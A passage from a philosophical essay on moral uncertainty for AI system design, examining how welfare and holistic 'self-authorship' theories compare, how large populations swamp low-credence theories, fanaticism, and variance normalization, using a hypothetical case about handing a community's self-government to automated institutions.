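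MacAskill and colleagues discuss an ambiguity of this type. Sophie used to think that the welfare of her family and friends counts for more than that of strangers, and she now thinks everyone's welfare counts equally. Either her family and friends matter less than she thought or strangers matter more. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what changed her mind. If she came to prefer a simpler theory, she should probably conclude that her family and friends matter less. If she came to think it arbitrary whom she has close ties with, she should probably conclude that strangers matter more.

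By the same reasoning, a designer has a good case for holding welfare fixed if she began with the welfare theory and then wondered whether to add something to it. The welfare theory and every version of the hybrid can then give welfare the same value. The case is weaker if she takes large values of k seriously because she decided that individual lives matter less than she had supposed.

### Theories that give welfare no value

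On a purely holistic theory, the value of an outcome depends only on self-authorship. Good lives add nothing to it, so the theory has no content in common with the welfare theory. The doctor's method cannot compare the two theories, because no patient's cure is worth the same on both.

A third theory that combines the holistic and individualist ones might make their stakes comparable. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, artistic and scientific achievement, or both have value, but who knows how he would weigh them if both did. He can assume that each is worth the same whether or not the other has value, and so compare the theory on which only pleasure counts with the one on which only achievement does. In the same way, a designer who accepts k = 100 for the hybrid could give the purely holistic theory S = 100.

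The link is only as well justified as the hybrid's exchange rate, and some people will reject it altogether. In the same discussion, Beth shares Abel's doubts but is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both had value. MacAskill and colleagues think she can reasonably believe that the theories on which only one of them has value are also incomparable. Many holists probably take a similar view of welfare and self-authorship.

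Several links can also contradict each other. MacAskill and colleagues show this with pleasure, knowledge and beauty, and the same problem arises with holistic goods. Suppose one theory values a unit of welfare the same as a unit of self-authorship, another values a unit of self-authorship the same as a unit of ecological health, and a third values a unit of ecological health the same as two units of welfare. If each good keeps its value from theory to theory, one unit of welfare is worth the same as two. MacAskill and colleagues report Tarsney's reply that we should assume a constant value only by default, and that someone who accepts all three rates must explain why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. They object that this requires her to already have beliefs about how the theories compare, which the sceptic says she need not have.

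The same difficulty arises between individualist theories. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, on which a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the person is, are both individualist, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that their stakes are hard to measure in a common unit. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one might seem to be a suitable unit.

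Now let the prioritarian value of a life be the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.) The exchange rate depends on whose life we use, and neither theory provides a basis for choosing.

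By this standard the additive hybrid is an easier case than prioritarianism, since it matches the welfare theory one for one in every case we examine. A purely holistic theory is a harder case, though I think only in degree. With prioritarianism we can at least rule out extreme scales. MacAskill and colleagues find it clearly implausible that a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism. Similar judgements put some limits on S too. It would be strange if ending the self-government of 1,000 people were as bad as losing a billion good lives, or no worse than a minute's headache. But the range between those extremes is enormous, and in the Handover case the recommendation changes at 90.

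### Matching theories by structure

Structural approaches compare theories by how the values they assign are distributed, regardless of what the theories are about. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options in a decision as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Variance normalization instead gives every theory's values the same spread. The main attraction of these approaches is that either can provide a common unit for the welfare theory and a purely holistic theory.

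If Keep and Hand over are the only options, Lockhart's rule sets S equal to the whole welfare gain from handing over, 10 good lives. Keep then wins only if the credence in self-authorship is above 0.5, so a holistic theory with a credence of 0.1 again makes no difference. If better institutions raised the gain from handing over to 100 good lives, S would also rise to 100, even if no holist had changed her view. Greaves and Ord point out that a rule based only on the options in the present decision gives different comparisons in different decisions, while a rule based on all possible options is hard to define precisely.

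The approach also fails to preserve agreement between theories. On a hybrid theory with k = 110, Keep is worth 110 and Hand over 10. The gap is 100, compared with 10 on the welfare theory, so Lockhart's rule divides the hybrid's values by ten. A good life then counts for a tenth as much on the hybrid as on the welfare theory, even though the two agree completely about good lives. At a credence of 0.1 in the hybrid, matching the theories on welfare favours Keep by 11 to 10, while Lockhart's rule favours Hand over by 9 to 1 and would do so even if k were a million.

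MacAskill and colleagues make this objection with a theory that counts animals as well as humans, and they add the case of Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people do, and finally that his own happiness does. Most of us would say that less is at stake on each successive view. On a structural account, the total at stake stays constant until the last step, so each time he gives up one value, the remaining ones become more important. Likewise, a holist who stopped believing in the value of civilizations would have to conclude that each person's welfare mattered more than she had thought. This is hard to believe, and it counts heavily against structural methods as accounts of how theories really compare. MacAskill and colleagues still think it can be right to act on such a method when theories can't be compared at all, which may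 well be true of the purely holistic theory.

### One scale for every theory

MacAskill and colleagues defend the view that theories already assign value on a common scale, which would mean that nobody needs to match them. They argue by analogy with mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are ultimately facts about which things are heavier than others. Others think that each object has a certain amount of mass in itself, so everything could be twice as massive in a world otherwise just like ours. If options have amounts of choice-worthiness in themselves, two theories can likewise rank every option and every gamble identically but differ in how much is at stake.

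On this view, each value of S gives a different purely holistic theory. S is 10 on one, 1,000 on another, and so on without end, and the designer has to divide her credence among them. The view answers the sceptics' general argument, because a theory now includes more than its ranking. But a person who doubts that options have such properties may still find some theories incomparable, as MacAskill and colleagues accept. They also admit that their account does not show which comparisons are true, and to work that out they recommend the usual methods of moral philosophy, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical argument.

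The purely holistic theory therefore has the same problem as k. Greaves and Ord discuss "hysterical" theories, on which everything matters a million times more than on the natural version. They say a designer can easily keep such a theory from taking over by giving it a very low credence. That is easy when a natural version exists for comparison, but we don't know the natural value of S for the end of a people's self-government, so it is unclear which versions of holism are hysterical.

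### Letting the decision-maker settle the comparison

According to Stefan Riedener's constructivism, a comparison between theories is the outcome of an ideal deliberation, conducted under certain epistemic norms by someone who is unsure which theory is true. There are no prior facts about how theories compare for the deliberation to discover. Greaves and Ord describe a related view, subjectivism, by analogy with credences. Some philosophers think that a rational person must have a definite set of credences but may choose among many such sets. Subjectivists think the same about the scales used to compare theories. Riedener has also proved a theorem for moral uncertainty that resembles the theorems deriving probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences.

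In the Handover case, a designer might deliberate about the choice itself. If she decides that Keep and Hand over would be equally appropriate at a credence of 0.1, then S is 90 for her. To be consistent, she must then favour Keep at a credence of 0.2 and Hand over at 0.05.

Jacob Ross makes a similar proposal, and MacAskill and colleagues object that it gets the explanation backwards. In their example, Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Singer's view of what she owes the poor. We think she should give because so much is at stake if Singer is right. We don't first decide that she should give and then infer the stakes. The objection also matters in practice to the designer, who wanted a method that would tell her what an AI system should recommend in cases like this one. If she has to judge such a case before she can find S, the method can only extend her judgement to other cases.

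Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, gives a more modest account of when a comparison is justified. In an example from the paper, Extani is unsure whether he may eat fish because he can't decide between the moral theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had given him a numerical formula, he would have no reason to think the two formulas used the same units.

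Inti has the same question, but her doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, for the frustration of going without. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she values eating it at −6 and avoiding it still at −1. With equal credence in each, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she should avoid it. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself, from her own evidence and in the same unit.

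A designer who takes the land ethic from Leopold and the welfare theory from an economics textbook is in Extani's position, and so is an AI system that collects moral theories from everything ever written about them. To be in Inti's position, the designer has to judge how many good lives self-government would be worth if it had value of its own, and only her own intuitions will justify her answer. Two designers who both give the self-authorship theory a credence of 0.1 could settle on S = 50 and S = 500 after equally careful thought, and their systems would then give the same 1,000 people opposite recommendations.

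## How large populations let individualist theories swamp holistic ones

The choice between S = 50 and S = 500 stops mattering in a larger community. With a credence of 0.1 in the self-authorship theory, Hand over wins above about 556 people if S is 50 and above about 5,556 if S is 500, so an AI system would recommend it for a town of 10,000 either way. Each extra person adds to the gain from handing over, while the value of self-authorship stays the same, so in a large enough population the welfare theory settles the decision even if its credence is very low. This is *swamping*, in which a theory with low credence settles nearly every decision because its stakes are larger.

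### How the Total View comes to prevail

Greaves and Ord study swamping, which they call overpowering, among theories that rank populations of different sizes. All the theories they consider are individualist. They exclude theories that rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, theories whose rankings are incomplete or cyclic, and theories on which an outcome's value depends on whether it is the actual one. They assume that the stakes of different theories are comparable, but their main result doesn't depend on the exchange rate between them, provided the rate stays the same as the population grows.

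Besides the Total View and the Average View, they consider two other groups of theories. On *variable value* theories, each extra person adds less value the more people there already are. On *person-affecting* theories, the only people who count are those who exist already or those who will exist whatever we do.

The simplest scenario adds one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose a population has an average well-being of 50 and the new person would have 10. On the Total View, the addition is worth 10 whatever the population's size. On the Average View it is bad, but the average falls by 40 divided by the new number of people, which is 4 in a population of ten and 0.04 in a population of 1,000. On variable value theories, any loss also shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and on person-affecting theories the addition makes no difference. Someone with a credence of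 0.001 in the Total View and 0.999 in the Average View should therefore add the person once the population passes about 4,000. If a unit of average well-being counts a million times as much as a unit of total well-being, the threshold rises to about 4 billion.

This is the opposite of the common intuition that such additions are good in a small population and bad in a large one. Philosophers proposed variable value theories largely to fit that intuition, but someone who divides her credence among all these theories ends up following the Total View when the population is large.

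In one of the remaining two scenarios, the choice is whether to take a risk that would make present people slightly better off but might cause human extinction. In the other, present people can accept a loss so that humanity settles other planets. The stakes for present people are limited in both, but on the Total View the value of avoiding extinction or settling space rises in proportion to the number of future lives. With enough future lives, that value outweighs what present people give up, at any credence in the Total View above zero.

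Strictly, the theory that prevails is often a *critical-level* theory, on which a new life adds its well-being minus some fixed level. The Total View sets that level at zero. Credences in several critical-level theories act together like credence in a single one. For example, a credence of 0.4 in the Total View and 0.1 in a theory with critical level α has the same effect as a credence of 0.5 in a theory with critical level α/5. If most future lives would fall below the combined level, swamping works against large populations.

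### Whether real populations are large enough

Greaves and Ord also estimate whether this would happen in practice. They suppose that humanity lasts another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, and that present people can reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 if they give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. With 70 trillion future lives, the reduction is worth 700 million lives, while present people give up well-being equivalent to 7 million lives. The Total View therefore prevails if its credence is more than about 1% of the credence in person-affecting theories, assuming that both kinds of theory give the same value to the well-being of present people.

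In the space settlement example, 100,000 planets are each inhabited for 200,000 years by a tenth as many people as Earth has, with lives half as good. Settling them lowers present people's quality of life by a tenth for a century. The Total View then prevails at a credence of about 1 in 100 million. These figures are speculative, but the Total View can prevail at a low credence even with much smaller ones. With ten settlements that last 1,000 years, the gain is still about 50 times the loss, so a credence of 2% would be enough.

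These estimates use a content-based comparison. Greaves and Ord find that swamping is harder to produce under structural methods and may not happen with realistic numbers.

### The Handover case with billions of people

Greaves and Ord do not discuss holism, but their condition for avoiding swamping applies to any theory opposed to the Total View. The theory must hold that the option favoured by the Total View is worse by an amount that grows without limit as the population grows. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious rival in population ethics meets this condition, apart from critical-level theories. A holistic theory with a fixed S does not meet it.

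The swamping in the Handover case doesn't depend on the Total View. If the same people exist under both options, critical levels cancel out, and person-affecting theories count everyone's gain too. Prioritarianism also adds up gains, though with different weights. A designer who rejects the Total View because of what it implies about creating people may still have most of her credence in theories that favour Hand over more strongly as the population grows. The Average View is an exception, because it values handing over at 0.01 whether there are 1,000 people or a trillion.

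With g for the gain per person in good lives, which is 0.01 here, the earlier condition for Keep to win becomes

N < (p / (1 − p)) × (S / g).

Suppose that the end of self-authorship is as bad as the loss of 8 billion good lives, roughly one for every person alive today.

| Credence in the self-authorship theory | Population above which Hand over wins |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 8.1 billion |
| 0.1 | about 89 billion |
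| 0.5 | 800 billion |
| 0.9 | 7.2 trillion |
| 0.99 | about 79 trillion |

The larger populations in the table include future people, who belong in the sum because handing over is permanent. If each of the 70 trillion future people in Greaves and Ord's extinction example gains 1% of a good life, Keep wins only if our credence in holism is above about 0.989. Their settlement example implies about 140 quadrillion people, and with the same gain per person, a credence of 1 in 175,000 in the welfare theory is enough for Hand over to win. More confidence in holism gives little protection, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the population needed for Hand over to win only about tenfold.

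### Holistic value that grows, and welfare value that doesn't

A holist can reply that S should grow as the future gets longer, because losing self-government for a million years seems much worse than losing it for a century. If each century of self-government is worth s good lives, and n people live in each century, then over T centuries Keep has an expected choice-worthiness of p × s × T, and Hand over has (1 − p) × g × n × T. Because T appears in both, the length of the future no longer affects which option wins. With 7 billion people per century and s = 8 billion, Keep wins at any credence above about 0.009, compared with 0.989 when S was 8 billion for the whole million years.

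The same cancellation occurs if a holistic theory counts civilizations and each has a similar number of people, but not if a single civilization becomes more crowded. A nation of a billion people is not obviously a thousand times as self-governing as a nation of a million. So if n is large enough, the welfare theory still outweighs a holistic theory that lets value grow with time or with the number of civilizations.

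Some holistic values could grow faster than the population. McTaggart denied that a relation between two people has any value of its own. Suppose he was wrong, and that self-government adds value equal to a billionth of a good life for every pair of citizens. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population, so above about 2 billion people holism swamps the welfare theory, and Keep wins with a credence of only 0.01 in holism.

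Swamping can also fail if the value of welfare has an upper limit. Suppose a total of W good lives is worth W × B / (W + B), which is close to W when W is much smaller than B and never reaches B. Let B be a trillion, S be 8 billion and p be 0.1. Suppose also that there is one good life for each person under Keep.

| Population | Expected choice-worthiness of Keep | Expected choice-worthiness of Hand over | Recommendation |
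|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 800 million | about 88 million | Keep |
| 1 trillion | 800 million | about 2.2 billion | Hand over |
| 100 trillion | 800 million | about 87 million | Keep |

The Keep option wins in the largest population because total welfare is already so near its limit that another 1% adds little. But this makes the value of helping someone depend on how many other people are doing well, including people she will never affect. A designer who protected self-government this way would have to accept that curing a painful disease is worth less in a more populous universe.

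### A hybrid theory swamped by its own welfare term

The hybrid theory W + k × a has a different problem. It values good lives as the welfare theory does, so Hand over is worth 0.01 × N on the hybrid too. With k = 8 billion, the hybrid favours Hand over in any population above 800 billion, even if the designer is certain that the hybrid is true.

When the hybrid is combined with the welfare theory, the combination favours Keep only if N is below p × k / g. At a credence of 0.99 in the hybrid, that limit is 792 billion, compared with 79 trillion for a purely holistic theory with the same stakes. Even full credence in the hybrid protects self-authorship only up to the same N as a credence of 0.5 in the purely holistic theory.

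A holist who cares about welfare can avoid this by multiplying the two goods instead of adding them. Suppose each good life counts for 1 + m in a self-governing society and 1 in any other, even though the person living it is no better off. If both theories give the same value to a good life without self-government, Keep wins when p × m is more than 0.01, whatever the population. At a credence of 0.1, Keep therefore wins only if self-government raises the value of each life by more than 10%. Many holists who would say that self-government is worth 8 billion lives may not want to make such a demanding claim about every life in the society.

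### Lexical theories dominate at any credence

No population is large enough to swamp a theory that gives self-authorship lexical priority. If we treat the theory's stakes as infinite, a credence of one in a billion is enough for it to determine the choice here and in many other cases. An AI system that followed the theory would have to oppose an automated vaccination programme that saved a million lives if the programme made lasting self-government one trillionth less likely.

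Dominance doesn't reliably help self-authorship either. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.001 in lexical priority for self-authorship and 0.002 in lexical priority for the integrity of ecosystems, which automated institutions would protect better. If these two goods are equally important, the system recommends Hand over, and the other 0.997 of its credence has no influence. A designer could exclude theories with infinite stakes as badly formed. Greaves and Ord point out that this wouldn't solve the general problem, because theories with finite stakes can also prevail at arbitrarily low credences.

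### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give reasons to doubt that non-additive individualist theories, such as the Average View, would support holism against enormous populations. They call a theory *additive* if each life contributes an amount of value that doesn't depend on the other lives. The Average View isn't additive, but it behaves as if it were when there is a large *background population*, meaning people and animals who exist whatever we choose.

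Adding a person with well-being w to a background population whose average is c changes the overall average by (w − c) divided by the new number of people. If the background is huge, that divisor is almost the same for every option. Ranking options by the overall average then gives the same result as ranking them by the sum of w − c over the people affected, which is how a critical-level theory with a critical level of c ranks them.

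In one of their examples, 10 billion people have a well-being of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a well-being of 1.5. With no background population, raising everyone to 2 is better on the Average View, however many people we could create. But if we could create a trillion, then by their formula a background of about 3.4 billion lives with an average well-being of zero is enough to make creating the new people better.

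Real background populations are far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹⁷ beings capable of welfare have lived on Earth, most of them wild animals. Counting only mammals since the dinosaurs died out, and weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, still gives about 10¹³. Variable value theories also converge with critical-level theories, and many egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism. One exception is a theory on which a person's weight falls sharply as the number of people worse off than them grows. It converges with a theory that gives the worse off absolute priority.

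An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020), calculates the value of avoiding extinction in an example. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁷ future people would have a well-being of 2, and compare creating them with raising 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5. On the Average View, with no background population, creating the future people is worth about twice as much as the improvement. With a background population of 10¹³ with an average well-being of zero, it is worth about 4,000 times as much, and with 10²⁰, about 40 million times as much. A supporter of the Average View could count only those whom our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who accept this version and have the same information could then work against each other merely because they act at different times.

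None of this makes the self-authorship theory equivalent to the welfare theory. Tarsney and Thomas assume that an outcome's value depends only on the welfare of the lives in it, but on the self-authorship theory, Keep is better than Hand over even if every life goes worse under Keep. A background population of dead mammals doesn't change that ranking.

Tarsney and Thomas's formal results don't depend on lives being the bearers of value, so they also apply to civilizations. If a theory ranks worlds by the average quality of their civilizations, a large background of other civilizations would make its ranking nearly additive. But this would not protect the theory from swamping. If there were a million other civilizations, the end of self-authorship in one would lower the average by about a millionth as much as if that civilization were alone, while the gain in welfare would stay the same. Convergence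 affects how a theory ranks options and the relative sizes of differences within it, but it doesn't raise the theory's stakes relative to those of its rivals. They also treat the existence of other civilizations as speculative.

### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Dominance by a lexical theory with a credence of one in a billion is an example of *fanaticism*, in which a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes determines a decision. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is hard to avoid without unacceptable consequences. In its story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the years by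 ten for a tiny extra risk. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a chance of working below 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky prospects must have at least one of three features:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain good, however large, an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger finite good is better.
- *Timidity*: sometimes no increase in the size of a good, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
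- *Intransitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If we rank prospects by expected value, a theory is reckless exactly when the value of the good has no upper limit, and timid when it has one. Beckstead and Thomas mention the flourishing of human civilization over time as one such good, so holists face this problem too. If the value of self-government grows without limit as it lasts longer, a holistic theory can keep pace with growing total welfare, but it also recommends giving up a guaranteed thousand years of self-government for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently longer period. If the value of self-government has an upper limit, the holistic theory avoids this, but a welfare theory without a limit can then swamp it.

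Timidity has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas say that it can make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of space and time, as happened in the Handover case when welfare had an upper limit. It also tends to require extreme aversion to risk. Recklessness conflicts with principles that seem nearly undeniable. With a reckless theory, they can construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible outcomes. They also argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. In one of their cases, people who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to create infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinite value, they are likely to spend nearly all their resources on the research, and to continue until they are completely certain that infinite value is impossible.

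Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility must be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless theory. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.999 in theories whose values have an upper limit and 0.001 in one whose values don't. For any chance of success, however tiny, a large enough prize on that last theory will outweigh everything at stake on the others, so even being almost certain that value has a limit doesn't prevent recklessness.

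*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory is a tool we can sometimes set aside without being irrational, and that it breaks when values are huge. This is reasonable advice for a person, who can ignore an absurd recommendation. It is harder to apply to an AI system that maximizes expected choice-worthiness, because someone must specify in advance when the system should stop maximizing and what it should do instead.

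Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, draws on Larry Temkin's work to question ranking all possible futures on a single, transitive scale of welfare. A holist could use the same idea to deny that trillions of small gains must outweigh a civilization's self-government. But if rankings can be intransitive, Keep could be better than Hand over, Hand over better than Share, and Share better than Keep. Whatever the system recommended, another option would then be better.

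### Whether swamping is a mistake

Swamping may be the right response to high stakes. In a population of 100 trillion, handing over is worth a trillion good lives if the welfare theory is true. Ignoring that because the theory has a credence of only 0.01 would be like leaving a house uninsured because it probably won't burn down. Greaves and Ord use the same comparison, noting that people sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%.

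Some cases of swamping seem to refute expected choice-worthiness. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence in the view that it is very good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't control anyone's decisions. They also discuss Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks for the victim's wallet and promises any finite reward the victim names in return. If the victim thinks there is any chance that the mugger is telling the truth, a large enough promise makes it worth handing over the wallet.

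They distinguish the two kinds of case partly by credence. Given the state of the debate, they think credence in the Total View and critical-level theories should probably be at least 1%, far above a reasonable credence that burning cats is good. By this test, most of the thresholds in the Handover case resemble insurance. Even when the self-authorship theory has a credence of 0.99, the welfare theory has 0.01, and many careful people hold that view.

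Greaves and Ord also consider how repugnant the recommendation is. They say that in the cases of extinction risk and space settlement, it overrides only mild preferences. Many people would object much more strongly in the Handover case, where self-government ends permanently in return for a 1% improvement in each life.

The objection resembles the one to the Repugnant Conclusion, the Total View's implication that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent lives. Greaves and Ord show that averaging over theories leads to a similar conclusion about lives barely above the combined critical level, even if the credence in all critical-level theories, including the Total View, is tiny. The same reasoning applies to a holistic theory with fixed stakes. For any flourishing, self-governing civilization, expected choice-worthiness ranks some vast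 population of such lives without self-government higher. Greaves and Ord think it is much more plausible to treat this type of result as a refutation.

Someone who finds Hand over repugnant might blame the welfare theory, since a person certain of that theory would hand over even for 1,000 people. She could lower her credence in it, but unless she lowers it to zero, the method will still recommend Hand over when the population is large enough. That gives her a reason to doubt the method as well as the theory. Greaves and Ord don't think this reaction is unreasonable, but they say it leaves the difficult question of what to use instead.

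They favour, at most, a limited repair that changes the method only for extreme combinations of low probability and high stakes. This would be the worst outcome for holism. If the system disregarded theories with a credence below one in a million, lexical holism at one in a billion would lose its influence, while a welfare theory with a credence of 0.01 would still win once the population exceeded 79 trillion. To protect holistic value, a method has to limit the influence of high stakes at ordinary credences too. Variance normalization, which is meant to give equally probable theories an equal say, does this, and a moral parliament might do it through bargaining.

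## Variance normalization and what it does to holistic theories

Swamping happens because expected choice-worthiness sets no limit on how much a theory's stakes can count. Variance normalization sets one by giving every theory's values the same spread. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the method its fullest defence. It has four steps:

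1. For each theory, take the choice-worthiness of every option and subtract the mean.
2. Divide the results by the theory's standard deviation. This is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
3. Multiply by the credence in the theory.
4. Add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

Step 2 produces z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities that have no common unit. The table shows the results for the community of 1,000, with self-authorship as a matter of degree.

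| | Welfare theory | Normalized | Self-authorship theory | Normalized | Total if credence in self-authorship is 0.1 | Total if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | −1.39 | S | 1.22 | −1.13 | −0.60 |
| Share | 8 | 0.46 | S/2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Hand over | 10 | 0.93 | 0 | −1.22 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The standard deviation of the self-authorship theory is about 0.41 × S, so S cancels out when we divide by it. Hand over wins if the credence in self-authorship is below about 0.27, Share wins between 0.27 and 0.60, and Keep wins above 0.60. Under the Borda rule, Share did not win at any credence. A designer who uses variance normalization doesn't have to decide how many good lives self-government is worth, because the spread of each theory's values determines the exchange rate.

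### Why equal spread might mean equal influence

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord appeal to a principle of *equal say*, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They want the method to be neutral about which theory is true.

Matching two theories in a single case can easily violate this principle. Suppose a designer sets S equal to the gain from handing over in a community of 1,000, which is 10 good lives. With a credence of 0.1 in self-authorship, Hand over then wins in any community of more than 111 people. If she matches the theories in a population of a trillion instead, S is 10 billion good lives, and Keep wins in any population below about 111 billion. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about the Total and Average Views. The Total View determines almost every real decision if we match the two in a world with one person,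 and the Average View does if we match them in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

They give two arguments that equalizing variance is the right way to give theories equal influence. One starts from a theory on which all options are equally good. Such a theory never affects a decision, so we can measure another theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of this kind.

With two options, each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to them. Indifferent theories value both options equally, so they lie on the diagonal. In the community of 1,000, the welfare theory assigns 0 to Keep and 10 to Hand over. The nearest indifferent theory assigns 5 to both and is about 7.07 away. The self-authorship theory assigns S to Keep and 0 to Hand over, so it is about 0.707 × S from the diagonal. The two theories are equally far from the diagonal when S is 10.

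The same construction works in n dimensions when there are n options, and the distance is the standard deviation times the square root of n. Since n is the same for every theory, theories with equal distances have equal variances.

This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, theories have equal influence when the options' average distance from the median option is the same for every theory. If we count only the largest difference, they have equal influence when the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it is the only measure in this family that treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

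The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose we don't know how the rest of our credence is distributed, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory. This changes the choice between options A and B only if the other theories were almost exactly balanced between them. The added credence shifts the balance in proportion to the gap in value between A and B on that theory, so the chance of changing the decision is proportional to the gap. If the decision changes, the improvement according to that theory equals the gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between pairs of options is twice the variance. If theories have equal variance, adding a little credence to any one of them produces the same expected improvement according to that theory.

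Someone who thinks that influence is only the chance of changing a decision, however small the improvement, should equalize the average gap instead of the average squared gap. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to count the size of the improvement too. Their proof also relies on assumptions of ignorance. One of these, that the probability of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available, fits the Handover case badly because Keep and Hand over are available together.

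### Why equalizing the range works badly

Lockhart's rule, generally called range normalization, matches the values of every theory's best and worst options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject it because it ignores how the other options are distributed. They compare two types of theory. On a *Bipolar* theory, options cluster at two levels. An example is a theory on which violating rights is always wrong and everything else is permissible. On an *Outlier* theory, most options have similar value, but a few are extremely good or bad.

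In their example, Sophie has a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying. The other 0.99 is in a version of utilitarianism on which value can't exceed that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad as the worst outcome on the utilitarian theory, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban is 0.000001%.

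The threshold form of the self-authorship theory is Bipolar, because under it a people either governs itself or doesn't. If we combined it with Sophie's version of utilitarianism, range normalization over all possible options would make the end of one village's self-government as bad as replacing ten billion happy lives with ten billion lives of agony. An AI system with a credence of one in a million in the self-authorship theory would then sacrifice thousands of good lives to preserve the village's self-government.

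Variance normalization gives Bipolar theories less weight than Outlier theories. Suppose half the options have a value of 1 and half a value of −1 on a Bipolar theory, while on an Outlier theory 98% have a value of 0, 1% have 1 and 1% have −1. The standard deviations are 1 and about 0.14, so after normalization the gap between the best and worst options is 2 on the Bipolar theory and about 14 on the Outlier theory.

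While criticizing range normalization, Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each mentioned another possibility, which is to equalize across theories the gap between the mean and the worst option, or between the best option and the mean. Both rules treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory gives 99 options a value of 0 and one option −100, while another gives 99 options 0 and one option 100. The best option is 1 above the mean on the first theory and 99 above it on the second. Equalizing those two gaps would make every difference on the first theory count 99 times as much as the same difference on the second. A holist who thinks that only the loss of self-government matters has a theory like the first, and the rule would give it extra weight for no good reason.

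### Normalizing within one decision or across all of them

The calculation with Keep, Share and Hand over used a *narrow* method, which normalizes each theory using only the options in the current decision. A *broad* method normalizes each theory once, across all the decisions that someone might face.

If Keep and Hand over are the only options, narrow variance normalization gives 1 to the better option on each theory and −1 to the worse one. Keep then wins only if the credence in self-authorship is above 0.5, as under Lockhart's rule. This is a vote weighted by credence, and such votes can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that every narrow method of this type can produce cycles, using an example with three theories that have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. We can fit their example to the Handover case by adding two holistic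 theories. On the *undivided-authority theory*, the people should make all the decisions, and splitting the decisions is worst because nobody is then responsible. On the *partnership theory*, sharing the decisions is best, and it is worst for the people to lose them all.

| | Welfare theory (0.4) | Undivided-authority theory (0.3) | Partnership theory (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Hand over | Keep | Share |
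| Middle | Share | Hand over | Keep |
| Worst | Keep | Share | Hand over |

Share beats Keep and Hand over beats Share, each by 0.7 to 0.3, but Keep beats Hand over by 0.6 to 0.4. An AI system that considered one reform at a time would recommend moving from Keep to Share and then to Hand over, even though it would recommend Keep if it compared Keep and Hand over directly. Handing over is permanent, so the people could not correct the result.

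A narrow method can also change its recommendation when an option it did not recommend disappears. In the first table in this section, Share wins when the credence in self-authorship is 0.3. If Keep becomes impossible, only Share and Hand over remain, and Hand over wins by 0.7 to 0.3.

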